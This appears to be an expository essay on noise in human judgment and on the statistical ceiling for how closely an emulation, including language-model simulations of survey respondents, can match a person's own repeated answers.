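Lusk and Hammond (1991), in *Judgment in a dynamic task*, found that forecasters agreed more about the probability of a microburst, a sudden downdraught that endangers aircraft near the ground, when they received the values of the warning signs. In related work that Hammond and Lusk also reprint, forecasters watched storms develop and had to judge the signs for themselves. Their agreement on the sign they considered most important was close to zero. These are comparisons between people, so they don't measure occasion noise, but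 they suggest that supplying ready-made readings may matter. A researcher reading a paper also has to work out what the evidence is before weighing it, and a test that supplied a list of the paper's strengths and flaws would skip that step.

### Why reliability depends on what is forecast

Temperature and rainfall forecasts are at the other extreme from microburst forecasts. Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, found that they were highly accurate and that forecasters agreed closely.

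Close agreement between people can show that their occasion noise is low, even if nobody repeats a case. If two forecasters' noise is independent, the correlation between them cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Two equally reliable forecasters who correlate at 0.86, the median in the hail study, must therefore each have a reliability of at least 0.86. Low agreement doesn't show that occasion noise is high, because two people can disagree on every case and still each repeat their own answers exactly.

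Forecasters probably agree about temperature because the available information largely determines the answer. When it does not, the forecast depends more on how the forecaster happens to weigh that information that day.

Part of the difference between quantities is only arithmetic, however. Suppose a forecaster's within-person standard deviation, the typical size of the scatter around their own central answer, is 1 degree. Reliability is then

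reliability = (spread of central answers)² / [(spread of central answers)² + (within-person standard deviation)²]

where the spread is the standard deviation of the forecaster's central answers across different days. In a place where it is 10 degrees, reliability is 100/101, or 0.99. On a tropical island where it is 1 degree, reliability is 0.5. The forecaster is equally noisy in both places. A researcher would likewise look more reliable when rating a mixture of excellent and hopeless proposals than when rating a shortlist, without being any steadier.

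### Inferring noise from forecasts nobody repeated

Forecasters are difficult to test twice on the same question, such as the probability that a government will fall, because news arrives between the two occasions. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) found a way to estimate noise without repeated forecasts, by comparing the variation in forecasts with what happened. They used probabilities that people gave for geopolitical events in four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community.

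They explain the idea with a fair coin tossed twice. Forecasters give the probability of two heads. One forecaster sees the first toss and says 0.5 after a head and 0 after a tail. The variation in these forecasts is useful because it tracks the outcome. Their variance and their covariance with the outcome, a measure of how far the two move together, are both 0.0625.

Another forecaster hears the results of two tosses, one from the real pair and one irrelevant. This forecaster believes both count, and so says 1 if both are heads and 0 otherwise. The covariance with the outcome is still 0.0625, because the forecaster has the same amount of real information, but the variance rises to 0.1875, and the extra 0.125 is noise.

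The full model does the same subtraction on a hidden scale. It represents a forecaster's reading of the evidence as one normally distributed variable, *Z*₀, and the forces that decide the event as another, *Z*\*, with the event happening if *Z*\* is above zero. Then

- bias = mean of *Z*₀ − mean of *Z*\*
- information = covariance of *Z*₀ and *Z*\*
- noise = variance of *Z*₀ − covariance of *Z*₀ and *Z*\*

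The model has to assume that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise, because those who knew about them would correct for them. Their forecasts would then look just like those of people with less information and no noise. The model also needs many events, and it estimates a single level of noise for a whole group, treating its members as interchangeable.

Noise in this sense includes more than occasion noise. In the coin example, the second forecaster would make the same forecast after hearing the same two tosses again, so a test-retest study would measure no occasion noise, although noise in the model is 0.125. Someone who always overrates the chance of a coup in one part of the world would also add to the model's noise, even while repeating the same forecast every time. So would a lasting difference between optimists and pessimists in the same group, because the model has only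 one bias term for the whole group.

Satopää and colleagues used the model to study why three things improved forecasts in the tournaments: training in probabilistic reasoning, working in teams, and selecting the most talented forecasters. All three helped mainly by reducing noise, even the training, which was meant to reduce bias. This is good evidence that much of the unhelpful variation in forecasts is avoidable. The finding doesn't show whether trained forecasters would repeat their own answers more closely or had only stopped relying on irrelevant news that would have misled them the same way every time.

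The same team's follow-up, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2021), found that simple averaging of different people's forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise. That noise includes lasting differences between people as well as each person's variation from one occasion to the next. Averaging one person's repeated forecasts would reduce only the second kind, so the benefit of averaging a crowd is a poor guide to how much each member's forecasts vary between occasions.

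### Judges who tasted the same wine three times

Published studies in which the same reviewer scores the same paper, abstract or proposal twice are very hard to find. The phrase "test-retest reliability" tends to mean something else in this field. In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) describe test-retest studies of peer review as replication across different panels, with different reviewers. One obstacle is probably reviewers' memory, and another is that a paper has usually changed by the time it returns to the same reviewer.

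*An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) reports the best-known repeat test of people who evaluate quality for a living. It tested between 65 and 70 expert judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each round of 30 wines included three samples from the same bottle. Only about 10 percent of the judges scored all three within a single medal group. Another 10 percent sometimes scored the same wine anywhere from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than those they liked.

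Requiring three matching answers is a stricter test than requiring two. A judge who put a wine in their usual medal group 60 percent of the time would do so on all three tastings only 22 percent of the time. Even so, the result is striking because the samples came from one bottle and were tasted in one round, with no time for tastes to change.

These figures are not a safe guide to how much reviewers of research vary, because a reviewer can reread a passage and check a calculation, while a wine judge relies on a brief sensation that the previous wine may affect. The experiment does show that experts using an official scoring scale may still score the same wine differently when they taste it again.

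### What disagreement between reviewers leaves unknown

Most studies of peer review compare different reviewers. In one of the most cited, Pier and colleagues (2018) ran a mock review of 25 real proposals that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded. Erosheva and colleagues report that the 83 ratings gave an estimated reliability between reviewers of zero, and that other writers have cited this as evidence that peer review is arbitrary.

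Erosheva and colleagues object that all 25 proposals were good. A narrow range of true differences lowers reliability, as on the tropical island. When they examined applications to the NIH and another reviewing body across the whole range of quality, their reliability estimates were above 0.6. When they kept only the best proposals, estimates of zero became quite likely.

In *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, an account of the study, Hamilton (2018) quotes a member of Pier's team as saying that "people are internally consistent" but differ in how they translate the number of weaknesses into a score. This consistency is between a reviewer's criticisms and the same reviewer's scores. A reviewer could convert weaknesses into scores in the same way for years and still find three weaknesses in a proposal in March and six in the same proposal in June.

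Much larger data sets can separate some kinds of noise. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (Ward, Jones and Bornmann, 2026) analysed 239,521 ratings from H1 Connect, where experts recommend published biomedical papers as good, very good or exceptional. The experts also attach tags, such as "new finding" or "good for teaching". In the simplest model, differences in the judges' severity accounted for 26 percent of the variation in ratings, and differences between papers for 18 percent. A fuller model let each judge weight the tagged qualities differently. In that model, judges accounted for 61 percent of the variation, and papers and journals for 7 percent.

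Lasting severity is level noise, and lasting weights are stable pattern noise. If both are this large, reviewers differ greatly from one another, and an emulation would have much to get right beyond what any competent reviewer would say. But the 61 percent may be too high, because the paper also reports that the full model explains 42 percent of the variance in ratings, which is hard to reconcile with 61 plus 7 percent.

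Most occasion noise would fall in the part the model leaves unexplained, which is 32 percent by one of these figures and 58 percent by the other. That part would also include any lasting reaction to a paper that the tags don't capture. Some occasion noise may also be mistaken for the judges' preferences, because the expert who rates a paper also chooses its tags and might choose different ones on another day.

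Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, studied 134,991 reviews of grant applications to four Norwegian funders. They found much less evidence that some reviewers are consistently harsher than others. Removing every reviewer's general leniency or strictness would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5 percent. It is hard to say why the two studies' findings differ, because the studies differ in many ways, including the rating scale and how reviewers come to judge a particular piece of work.

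Hesselberg and colleagues define occasion noise as Kahneman and his co-authors do, but their data cannot isolate it either. Their model leaves unexplained 55 percent of the variance in how far reviewers stray from the average score for an application. This is not the share of occasion noise in a score, because it covers only those deviations and mixes passing moods with settled opinions about particular applications, such as a reviewer's lasting dislike of a certain method.

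Their reliability figures do set some limits on a typical reviewer's own reliability. At the Research Council of Norway, the largest of the four funders, a single review had a reliability of 0.23, meaning that differences between applications explained 23 percent of the variation in scores. The other 77 percent was noise of all three kinds, in unknown proportions. A typical reviewer's own reliability could therefore be anywhere between 0.23 and 1, whereas the same reasoning put the hail forecasters' reliability between 0.86 and 1.

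At the top of that range, 1, each reviewer has firm personal opinions and would give every application the same score again next month, so an emulation of that reviewer could be held to a close match. At the bottom, 0.23, all reviewers have the same central answers and scatter around them, so there would be nothing individual to emulate. Researchers could find out where real reviewers fall by using Grimstad and Jørgensen's method with the consultants and slipping some of the same proposals into a later batch.

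## How closely an emulation can be shown to match a person

Suppose a researcher judges the same set of proposals twice and reaches the same verdict on a proposal 82 percent of the time. It seems that no emulation could match the researcher's recorded verdicts more often than that, because the best possible emulation would be a perfect copy of the researcher, which would be just as inconsistent.

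A system that leaves out the noise in a person's judgments matches a record of their answers better than a perfect copy, which would include the noise. The machine that always gave judge A's burglar 27 months is an example. The match still has a ceiling, but it is higher than the person's agreement with themselves, and it can rise if the person answers each case more times.

### Noise on both sides or on one

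Suppose judge A is equally likely to give the burglar 25 or 29 months on any occasion, whatever A said before. Two of A's sentences will match half the time and differ by 4 months the other half, so the mean squared difference between them is 8. A machine that always answers 27 is 2 months away from either sentence, so its mean squared error is 4, half as large.

The same ratio holds whenever a person's answers follow this model:

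answer = central answer + noise

The noise averages zero, has variance σ² (the square of the within-person standard deviation) and is independent from one occasion to the next. The central answer cancels when we subtract one of the person's answers from another, leaving two noise terms whose variances add, so the mean squared difference is 2σ². The difference between a recorded answer and the central answer contains only one noise term, so its mean square is σ². A fixed-answer emulation, which always gives its estimate of the person's central answer, can therefore come closer to the record than the person's own second attempt.

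An emulation given only the case cannot have an expected squared error below σ². An emulation might predict part of the noise if it also had information about the occasion, such as how tired the judge was, or if its builders had accidentally trained it on the answers they later used to test it. If an emulation's error is clearly below σ², its builders should check for such a leak, or for a mistake in their estimate of the person's noise, before accepting the result.

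### The ceiling for correlations

Suppose a person's central answers vary from case to case with variance *S*². As in the example of the temperature forecaster, the reliability *r* is *S*²/(*S*² + σ²), which is also the correlation between two sets of the person's answers. A perfect fixed-answer emulation gives the central answers themselves, and their correlation with one set of recorded answers is

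*S*² / [*S* × √(*S*² + σ²)] = √*r*

The software consultants' repeated estimates correlated at 0.70. If the same correlation held for a single person, the estimates from a perfect fixed-answer emulation of that person would correlate at 0.84 with one set of the person's own.

The square root may explain some of the confusion about ceilings. Researchers often report the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in the answers that a model accounts for. The retest correlation *r* is the ceiling for that share, while the ceiling for the unsquared correlation is the square root of *r*. This is also why the formulas fitted to the hail forecasters could miss some of the variation in the forecasts and still capture nearly all of the consistent part.

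Hill, Stead and colleagues (1995), in *Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use*, applied this reasoning to an early system for predicting people's film ratings. They asked 100 users to rate the same films again after six weeks. Twenty-two replied, and the correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.83 for the 19 whose answers the researchers kept. The best possible predictor would therefore correlate at 0.91 with a user's ratings. The system's predictions correlated at 0.62, far above the 0.22 for two well-known film critics but still well below that limit.

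Without a retest, it is hard to tell whether a predictor is as accurate as it can be or has stopped improving for some other reason. *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2004) reported that many new algorithms predicted film ratings with about the same error, 0.73 points on a five-point scale. The paper raised the possibility that people's own variability sets a "magic barrier" to accuracy. But algorithms that learn from the same kind of data can also miss the same patterns, which would produce a plateau too.

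### The ceiling for categories

If a person answers "yes" to a question 90 percent of the time and "no" 10 percent of the time, two of their answers to it match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. An emulation that always says "yes" matches any one answer with probability 0.90. The researcher in the opening example could be this consistent on every proposal, in which case the ceiling on an emulation's expected match rate would be 90 percent.

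For questions with any number of possible answers, the retest agreement *a* only narrows the ceiling to a range. Let *p*₁, *p*₂, … be the chances that the person gives each answer to a case, and let *m* be the largest of them. Two of the person's answers to the case match with probability *a* = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + …, and an emulation that always gives the person's most frequent answer matches with probability *m*.

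- No *p* is larger than *m*, so each *p*² is at most *m* × *p*. Adding these up gives *a* ≤ *m* × (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + …). The chances sum to 1, so *a* ≤ *m*.
- One of the terms in *a* is *m*², and none of the others is negative. So *m*² ≤ *a*, which means that *m* ≤ √*a*.

The ceiling therefore lies between *a* and √*a*. These bounds also hold for averages over many cases, because the average of several square roots is never more than the square root of the average. Pathologists who reread skin biopsies agreed with themselves 67 percent of the time, so perfect fixed-answer emulations of them would match one set of their readings between 67 and 82 percent of the time.

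Where the ceiling falls in that range depends on how the person's inconsistency is distributed. A second researcher might always make the same decision on 64 percent of proposals and decide the other 36 percent as if by coin toss. This researcher's retest agreement is also 82 percent (0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5). An emulation can do no better than chance on the coin-toss proposals, so the ceiling is 82 percent as well.

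Two verdicts on each proposal are not enough to tell these researchers apart, but four could be. The first researcher would split two against two on about 5 percent of proposals and the second on about 13.5 percent. The fingerprint examiners' wrong exclusions raised the same problem.

### A mistaken ceiling in machine learning

Developers often train and test language-processing systems on labels from human annotators. In a 2017 survey, Boguslav and Cohen found 20 published systems whose performance exceeded the agreement between two annotators. Many developers have claimed that this agreement is the ceiling on a system's performance, and the claim persisted after the survey. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found it in journal articles, university lectures and a well-known textbook's slides.

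Richie and colleagues tested the claim by simulation. Two simulated annotators sorted items into two classes. The higher an item's value on a single variable, the more likely each annotator was to choose the second class. A simple statistical model learned from 1,000 of their noisy labels and classified 100 new items. The average kappa was 0.16 between the two annotators and about 0.35 between the model and the annotators. The annotators followed the same rule and differed only by chance, so they could equally have been one person answering twice. Richie and colleagues point out that the result therefore also applies to retest agreement.

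They then made the annotators steadier and hid from the model a second variable that influenced the labels. With annotators who shared a rule, a model that always gave its best guess still beat their agreement in eight of nine combinations, losing only when the annotators were steadiest and the hidden variable mattered most. An emulation gains by omitting a person's noise, but when the person is steady this gain is small, and the emulation's own mistakes soon outweigh it. An emulation can in principle exceed the retest score, but it has to be accurate to do so.

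Richie and colleagues suggest that people kept believing human agreement was the ceiling for a system's performance partly because most systems were too crude to disprove it, and partly because the belief made systems look better than they were. It also led researchers to treat older tests as exhausted too early. One widely used set of word-similarity ratings was collected because systems had already matched human agreement on the older sets. Someone who stopped improving an emulation as soon as it matched the person's retest agreement would be making the same mistake.

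### What a score equal to the person's own shows

A sampling emulation, which varies its answers as the person's would vary from occasion to occasion, could match the person's retest agreement. If it reproduces this variation perfectly, each of its answers is statistically equivalent to another answer from the person, so its expected rate of agreement with the record is the same as the person's.

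| Measure of match with one recorded answer per case | Perfect sampling emulation, or the person again | Perfect fixed-answer emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared difference | 2σ² | σ² |
| Correlation, when reliability is 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Matching answers, when the person gives one of two answers 90 percent of the time | 82 percent | 90 percent |

Because the fixed-answer emulation scores higher, its builders can let it make some mistakes about the person and still match the retest score. If an emulation's usual answer to a case differs from the person's central answer by *d*, and its own answers scatter around that usual answer with variance *v*, its mean squared difference from a recorded answer is

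σ² + *v* + *d*²

A perfect sampling emulation (*v* = σ², *d* = 0) and a fixed-answer emulation that misses every central answer by one within-person standard deviation (*v* = 0, *d* = σ) both score 2σ². The score therefore cannot distinguish a perfect imitation from a system that is wrong about the person on every case.

A test based on correlation allows just as much error. If the person's reliability is 0.70, a fixed-answer emulation can match their retest correlation with a correlation of only 0.84 with their central answers, because 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.70. That emulation leaves 30 percent of the variation in the central answers unexplained.

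The ambiguity matters in practice because real systems tend to give consistent answers. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), simulations of survey respondents gave the same answer 95 to 96 percent of the time when rerun, compared with 80 percent for the respondents. Researchers commonly express a simulation's accuracy as a percentage of the human retest score, as *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) does. Scores on that scale can exceed 100 percent. A perfect fixed-answer emulation of the researcher who gives one verdict 90 percent of the time would score 110 percent.

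### Raising the ceiling with more answers

All these ceilings apply to a comparison with one recorded answer per case. Someone who wants a stricter test can ask the person more than once and average the answers. The noise in an average of *n* independent answers has variance σ²/*n*, while the variation between central answers stays the same. The average therefore has a reliability of

*nr* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

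This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910. The table applies it to a person whose single answers have a reliability of 0.70.

| Answers averaged per case | Reliability of the average | Ceiling for an emulation's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Only the evidence improves from the first row to the last; the person's consistency and the emulation stay the same. The ceiling therefore limits how close a match a given record can show, and a better record could reveal a closer one. The ceiling approaches 1 as the number of independent answers grows, though noisier people need more answers to reach the same level. Someone with a reliability of 0.50 would need to answer each case about nine times to reach the ceiling of 0.95 that four answers give here.

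Adding new cases does not have this effect. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* notes that errors of observation lower a correlation, and that making more observations does not remove the loss. A test on 1,000 questions instead of 100 would measure the emulation's score more precisely, but the expected score of a perfect fixed-answer emulation would still be 0.84.

### Correcting for the person's noise

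One can also estimate how well an emulation matches the central answers without collecting enough repeats to average the noise away. For squared differences, this means subtracting an estimate of σ² from the emulation's mean squared error against the person's recorded answers. Half the mean squared difference between the person's repeated answers estimates σ². For judge A, that is half of 8, or 4. A machine that is always 3 months too harsh has a mean squared error of 4 + 9 = 13 against A's recorded sentences. Subtracting 4 leaves 9, the square of the machine's 3-month deviation.

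For correlations, Spearman published a correction in 1904, while he was still a graduate student. Revelle (2014), in *Charles Spearman*, describes the paper as a founding statement of classical test theory, which treats an observed score as a true score plus an error. Spearman used the correction to argue that simple mental tests had correlated weakly with school achievement largely because both were badly measured. Applied to an emulation, it is

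corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(person's reliability × emulation's reliability)

A fixed-answer emulation always gives the same answer to the same question, so its reliability is 1. If it is perfect, the correction changes its observed correlation of 0.84 to 0.84/√0.70, which is 1. A perfect sampling emulation has the same reliability as the person, 0.70, so its observed correlation of 0.70 becomes 0.70/√(0.70 × 0.70), which is also 1. The correction removes the fixed-answer emulation's advantage, so that only the two systems' central answers are compared.

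The corrected figure can be very imprecise. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* reports a simulation with realistic values from tests of how well people suppress an automatic response. The true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1. When reliability is low, the correction divides by a small and uncertain number, which magnifies any error in the observed correlation.

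*Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* gives a formula for the uncertainty in a corrected correlation that includes the uncertainty in the reliabilities. Suppose a researcher answers 42 questions twice, with a retest correlation of 0.70, and a fixed-answer emulation correlates at 0.60 with the first set. The corrected correlation is 0.72. If we use the usual approximation for the standard error of a correlation and treat the two estimates as independent, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.96, or from a rough resemblance to a nearly perfect match. Most of this uncertainty comes from comparing the emulation with the researcher on only 42 questions, so more questions would narrow the interval, though they would not raise the ceiling.

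Even a precise correlation can hide a serious error. *Assessing test-retest reliability of psychological measures* gives an example with exam marks for 14 students. One teacher's marks correlate equally well with a colleague's whether they differ by about 1.5 points on average or about 46, as long as the marks rise and fall together. Likewise, the machine that is always 3 months too harsh on judge A's defendants would get a corrected correlation of 1, but subtracting squared errors would reveal the error. Correlations also rise with the spread of the cases, as with the forecaster on the tropical island, so investigators should estimate the person's reliability on the same sort of cases they use to test the emulation.

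### When the answers are not independent

Both of Spearman's formulas require the noise in one answer to be unrelated to the noise in the next, as *The Importance of the Assumption of Uncorrelated Errors in Psychometric Theory* (2014) stresses. People who remember their earlier answers violate this assumption. In an extreme case, three of Hill and colleagues' 22 volunteers gave second ratings identical to their first, which the researchers treated as copies and dropped. Someone who remembered only a third of their ratings would have been much harder to spot.

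Suppose a researcher with a true reliability of 0.70 remembers and repeats the first answer on a random third of the cases and judges the rest afresh. The observed retest correlation is then 1/3 + (2/3 × 0.70) = 0.80, which raises the apparent ceiling from 0.84 to √0.80 = 0.89. A perfect fixed-answer emulation still correlates at 0.84 with the first answers, so dividing by the apparent ceiling gives 0.94 instead of 1. Remembered answers therefore make the researcher look more consistent, and the emulation less faithful, than they are.

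Noise that lasts for a while has a similar effect. If a researcher is in a harsh mood all afternoon, averaging four answers from that afternoon will not remove the mood's effect, and the Spearman–Brown formula would overestimate the average's reliability. Spreading the answers over several weeks would help, but anything the researcher learned in those weeks could lower the retest correlation. That would cause the opposite error, because the correction would divide by too small a number and overstate how closely the emulation matches the researcher.

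The analysis can also introduce a dependence between sessions that was not in the answers. In a simulation in *Does the reliability of computational models truly improve with hierarchical modeling?*, estimating people's characteristics from two sessions jointly let each session's data influence the other's estimates, which pushed the retest correlation above its true value.

### Noise ceilings in neuroscience

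Neuroscientists who predict brain activity have the same problem, since showing someone the same picture twice does not produce the same scan. They call the best achievable score the noise ceiling. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* (Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the expected score of the true model of the responses, trained on unlimited data and tested on noisy data. Defined this way, the ceiling depends on the test data and not on the model being tested.

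One common method is to split the repeated scans into two halves and correlate the responses in one half with those in the other. Each half contains less data than the whole, so researchers adjust the correlation *r* to 2*r*/(1 + *r*), the Spearman–Brown formula with *n* = 2. Some then divide a model's accuracy by the ceiling so that laboratories with different amounts of noise can compare results. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues note that a more realistic ceiling would also account for the limited data used to train the model. The same applies to emulating a person, whose past answers are noisy and few, so even a well-designed system will estimate the central answers imperfectly.

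*Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions* (Snoek, Jack and colleagues, 2023) extended the noise ceiling to categorical judgments. Participants watched 2,400 short animations of faces and said which of six emotions, if any, each showed. The researchers tested seven theories about which facial movements signal which emotion. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the theories averaged 0.68 and the ceiling averaged 0.88.

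Snoek and colleagues estimated that ceiling from disagreement between participants, which suits theories that make the same prediction for everyone but not an emulation of one participant. If someone regularly sees anger where others see disgust, a general theory has to treat the difference as noise, but an emulation of that person could learn it and so score above 0.88. An individual's ceiling has to be estimated from that person's repeated answers, but on average only 38 of the roughly 2,000 answers analysed for each participant were to repeated animations.

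## Simulated individuals compared with people's own retests

Researchers now give language models a detailed record of one person and ask for the answers that person would give. These simulations are output-level emulations. In some studies, the people answered the same questions twice, and their consistency provides an estimate of the best score a simulation could get.

### A thousand Americans and their simulations

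Joon Sung Park and colleagues simulated 1,052 US adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. In the summer of 2024, each participant talked for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer about their life, work and views. They then completed a personality questionnaire and the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running US questionnaire on attitudes and circumstances, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

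For the November 2026 version, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 material about one participant at a time and asked it to answer as that participant. They always withheld the answer it had to predict. They scored 150 GSS questions, after dropping 27 that nearly duplicated interview questions, and counted only exact matches with the participant's first answer.

| Source of the answers | Match with participants' first answers (percent) |
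|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0 |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3 |
| Simulation from age, gender, race and politics | 60.4 |
| Simulation from other survey answers | 69.3 |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4 |
| Simulation from interview and survey answers | 72.8 |
| Model fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2 |
| Participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5 |

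Demographic facts alone were hardly more useful than giving everyone the most common answer. Adding the interview and survey answers together gained 12 points. Some of that gain required little insight into the person, because the interviews contained an explicit answer to about one question in ten. For another four in ten, they contained information from which the model could infer the answer.

The fine-tuned model had an advantage over the prompted simulations because the researchers had trained it on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the same questions it would be tested on. Someone emulating a researcher on a new problem would have no comparable set of answers from similar people.

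The average also combines different results for facts and opinions. On questions about facts and behaviour, the best prompted simulation matched 81 percent of answers and the retest matched 85 percent. On social and moral attitudes, the figures were 69 and 79 percent.

Park and two co-authors later founded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour, but they had designed the study and collected the data before then.

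### How far the best simulation is from a perfect one

The study's 2024 version divided the simulations' accuracy by the participants' own consistency. Its headline result was that the simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the people did themselves, a figure Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) cite in *Twin-2K-500*. The 2026 version reports accuracy and consistency side by side in its main text and gives the ratio only in a supplement. That ratio is 83 percent for interview simulations with the older model, GPT-4o, and 92 percent for the best prompted simulation.

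The ratio in "92 percent as accurate as the person" has no meaningful zero and can exceed 100 percent, so it doesn't mean the simulation is 8 percent short of perfect. Giving everyone the sample's most common answer, which requires no knowledge of the individual, scores 59.3/79.5, or 75 percent. If participants' two answers were independent, the bounds derived earlier imply that a perfect fixed-answer simulation would match between 79.5 percent and about 89 percent (√0.795) of their first answers, giving a ratio between 100 and 112 percent.

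The best prompted simulation is therefore about 7 points short of the participants' retest but 7 to 16 points short of a perfect simulation. The fine-tuned model is 4 to 14 points short of perfect. These figures support the claim that a simulation predicts a person's recorded answers nearly as well as the person's own second attempt does, but not that its picture of the person's views is nearly as accurate as the person's own.

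Suppose participants in a survey of yes/no questions give their usual answer to each question 88.4 percent of the time. They would then repeat their own answers on 79.5 percent of questions in a retest. A simulation would match 88.4 percent of their answers where it predicts the usual answer correctly and 11.6 percent where it doesn't. A simulation that scored 72.8 percent overall would therefore be wrong about the usual answer on 20 percent of the questions, and one that scored 79.5 percent, equal to the retest, would be wrong on 12 percent.

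If participants instead never waver on 59 percent of the questions and answer the other 41 percent as if by coin toss, their retest agreement is again 79.5 percent. But a score of 72.8 percent now means the simulation is wrong on 11 percent of the questions on which they have a settled answer. A simulation that equalled the retest would be wrong on none of them. The two sittings in the real study don't show which of these cases is closer to the truth.

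The comparison with the retest also slightly favors the simulations, because the interview and survey answers in the prompt came from the same wave of the study as the answers to be predicted. The best prompted simulation's score fell from 72.8 to 70.7 percent when it was measured against participants' second answers instead. The survey simulation lost 1.6 points and the interview simulation 0.9, but the demographic simulation lost only 0.1, so the second answers were not simply harder to predict in general.

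One explanation is that a person's mood that day affects all the answers they give in one sitting, so a simulation that sees some of them could pick up part of the occasion noise in the others. Another is that some participants' views or circumstances really changed in two weeks. In either case, the retest measures how well information from the first wave predicts answers in the second. The comparable figure for the simulation is 70.7 percent, almost 9 points below the participants' own.

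The 79.5 percent retest figure may be too high. Park and colleagues compared their participants with respondents in earlier GSS panels, who had answered the same questions every two years. Other researchers had used those panels to estimate reliability separately from real change. Across 131 questions, the correlations between the new participants' answers two weeks apart averaged 0.81, while the panel reliability estimates averaged 0.73. Some participants may have remembered their first answers, or people may answer more consistently online. If memory raised the retest figure, the range for the ceiling is also too high.

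Correcting for noise gives a more direct estimate of how well the simulations capture people's central answers. On questions with ordered answers, the best prompted simulation had a correlation of 0.64 with the participants, whose retest correlation was 0.76. Spearman's correction for noise in both sets of answers raises the 0.64 to 0.74. The benchmark for this corrected figure is 1, the value for a perfect simulation, because the retest correlation of 0.76 still includes noise. At 0.74, the simulation accounts for about 55 percent of the variation in people's central answers.

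### Personality traits and economic games

The personality questionnaire gives each person a score from 1 to 5 on five traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. Participants' two sets of trait scores had an average correlation of 0.95. The best prompted simulation reached 0.86 and the demographic simulation 0.73.

These correlations compare the five traits within one person. If most people are more agreeable than they are neurotic, a simulation with no knowledge of the individual can get much of that pattern right. Testing whether a simulation can tell people apart requires comparing different people on the same trait. By that measure, the interview simulation's correlation was only 0.56, compared with 0.86 for the retest. The best prompted simulation's trait scores were off by 0.47 points on average. The average error was 0.30 for the retest and 0.65 when everyone was given the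 sample average.

In the games, participants made decisions such as how much money to give another player. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best prompted simulation predicted their choices with an average error of 0.29, and the demographic simulation with an error of 0.27. The participants' own choices differed by an average of 0.21 when they played again. Predicting the sample average for everyone gave an error of 0.28, so the two-hour interview and the surveys did not improve the predictions.

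The retest error of 0.21 overstates the error a perfect simulation would make, for the same reason that retest agreement understates the ceiling. The difference between a person's two choices can't exceed the sum of their distances from the person's typical choice. A simulation that always gave the typical choice would therefore have an error of at least 0.105 and at most 0.21.

People's inconsistency also doesn't explain why the simulations did so badly. Within a single game, participants' first and second choices had an average correlation of 0.44, which would allow a perfect fixed-answer simulation to reach 0.66. The best prompted simulation reached 0.11. The simulations tended to choose more like a player who wanted only to maximise earnings, and telling the model more about the participant did not change that.

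### Steadier than the person and still wrong

Park and colleagues ran the simulations of 200 participants a second time with identical settings. The simulations repeated 95 to 96 percent of their GSS answers, while the participants themselves repeated 80 percent two weeks later. The gap was wider for personality questions, where the simulations repeated over 90 percent of their answers and the participants 58 percent, and for game choices, where the figures were nearly 90 percent and 53 percent.

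A simulation can be more consistent than the person it imitates and still give wrong answers. The simulation built from interviews and surveys failed to match about 27 percent of participants' first GSS answers, but changed only 5 percent of its own answers between runs. It must therefore have given the same mismatched answer in both runs at least 22 percent of the time. Some of these mismatches come from noise in the participant's answers, as when someone who usually says yes said no that day. The rest are systematic deviations, and running the simulation more often would not average them out.

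Some of the consistency may reflect the model more than the person. The researchers also ran a generic simulation with no information about anyone. The demographic simulation agreed with it on 75 percent of GSS answers, but with the actual participant on only 61 percent. When the prompt included interviews and surveys, the simulation agreed with the participant on 73 percent and with the generic simulation on 64 percent. The personal material does pull the answers towards the individual, but a high repeat rate alone would not show this.

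By contrast, the older model, GPT-4o, was about as consistent as the participants but less accurate than Opus 5.5. In a similar check on 100 participants, GPT-4o's interview simulations repeated 79 percent of their GSS answers, and the participants repeated 81 percent of theirs. Its accuracy was 65.6 percent, compared with 69.4 percent for Opus 5.5 with the same interviews.

After correction for noise on both sides, however, the two models score almost the same. Their correlations with participants are 0.65 for GPT-4o and 0.66 for Opus 5.5 on ordered questions, and 0.71 and 0.70 on yes/no questions. The newer model therefore seems to score higher on this survey largely because its answers are more consistent, with little improvement in what it infers about each participant from the interview.

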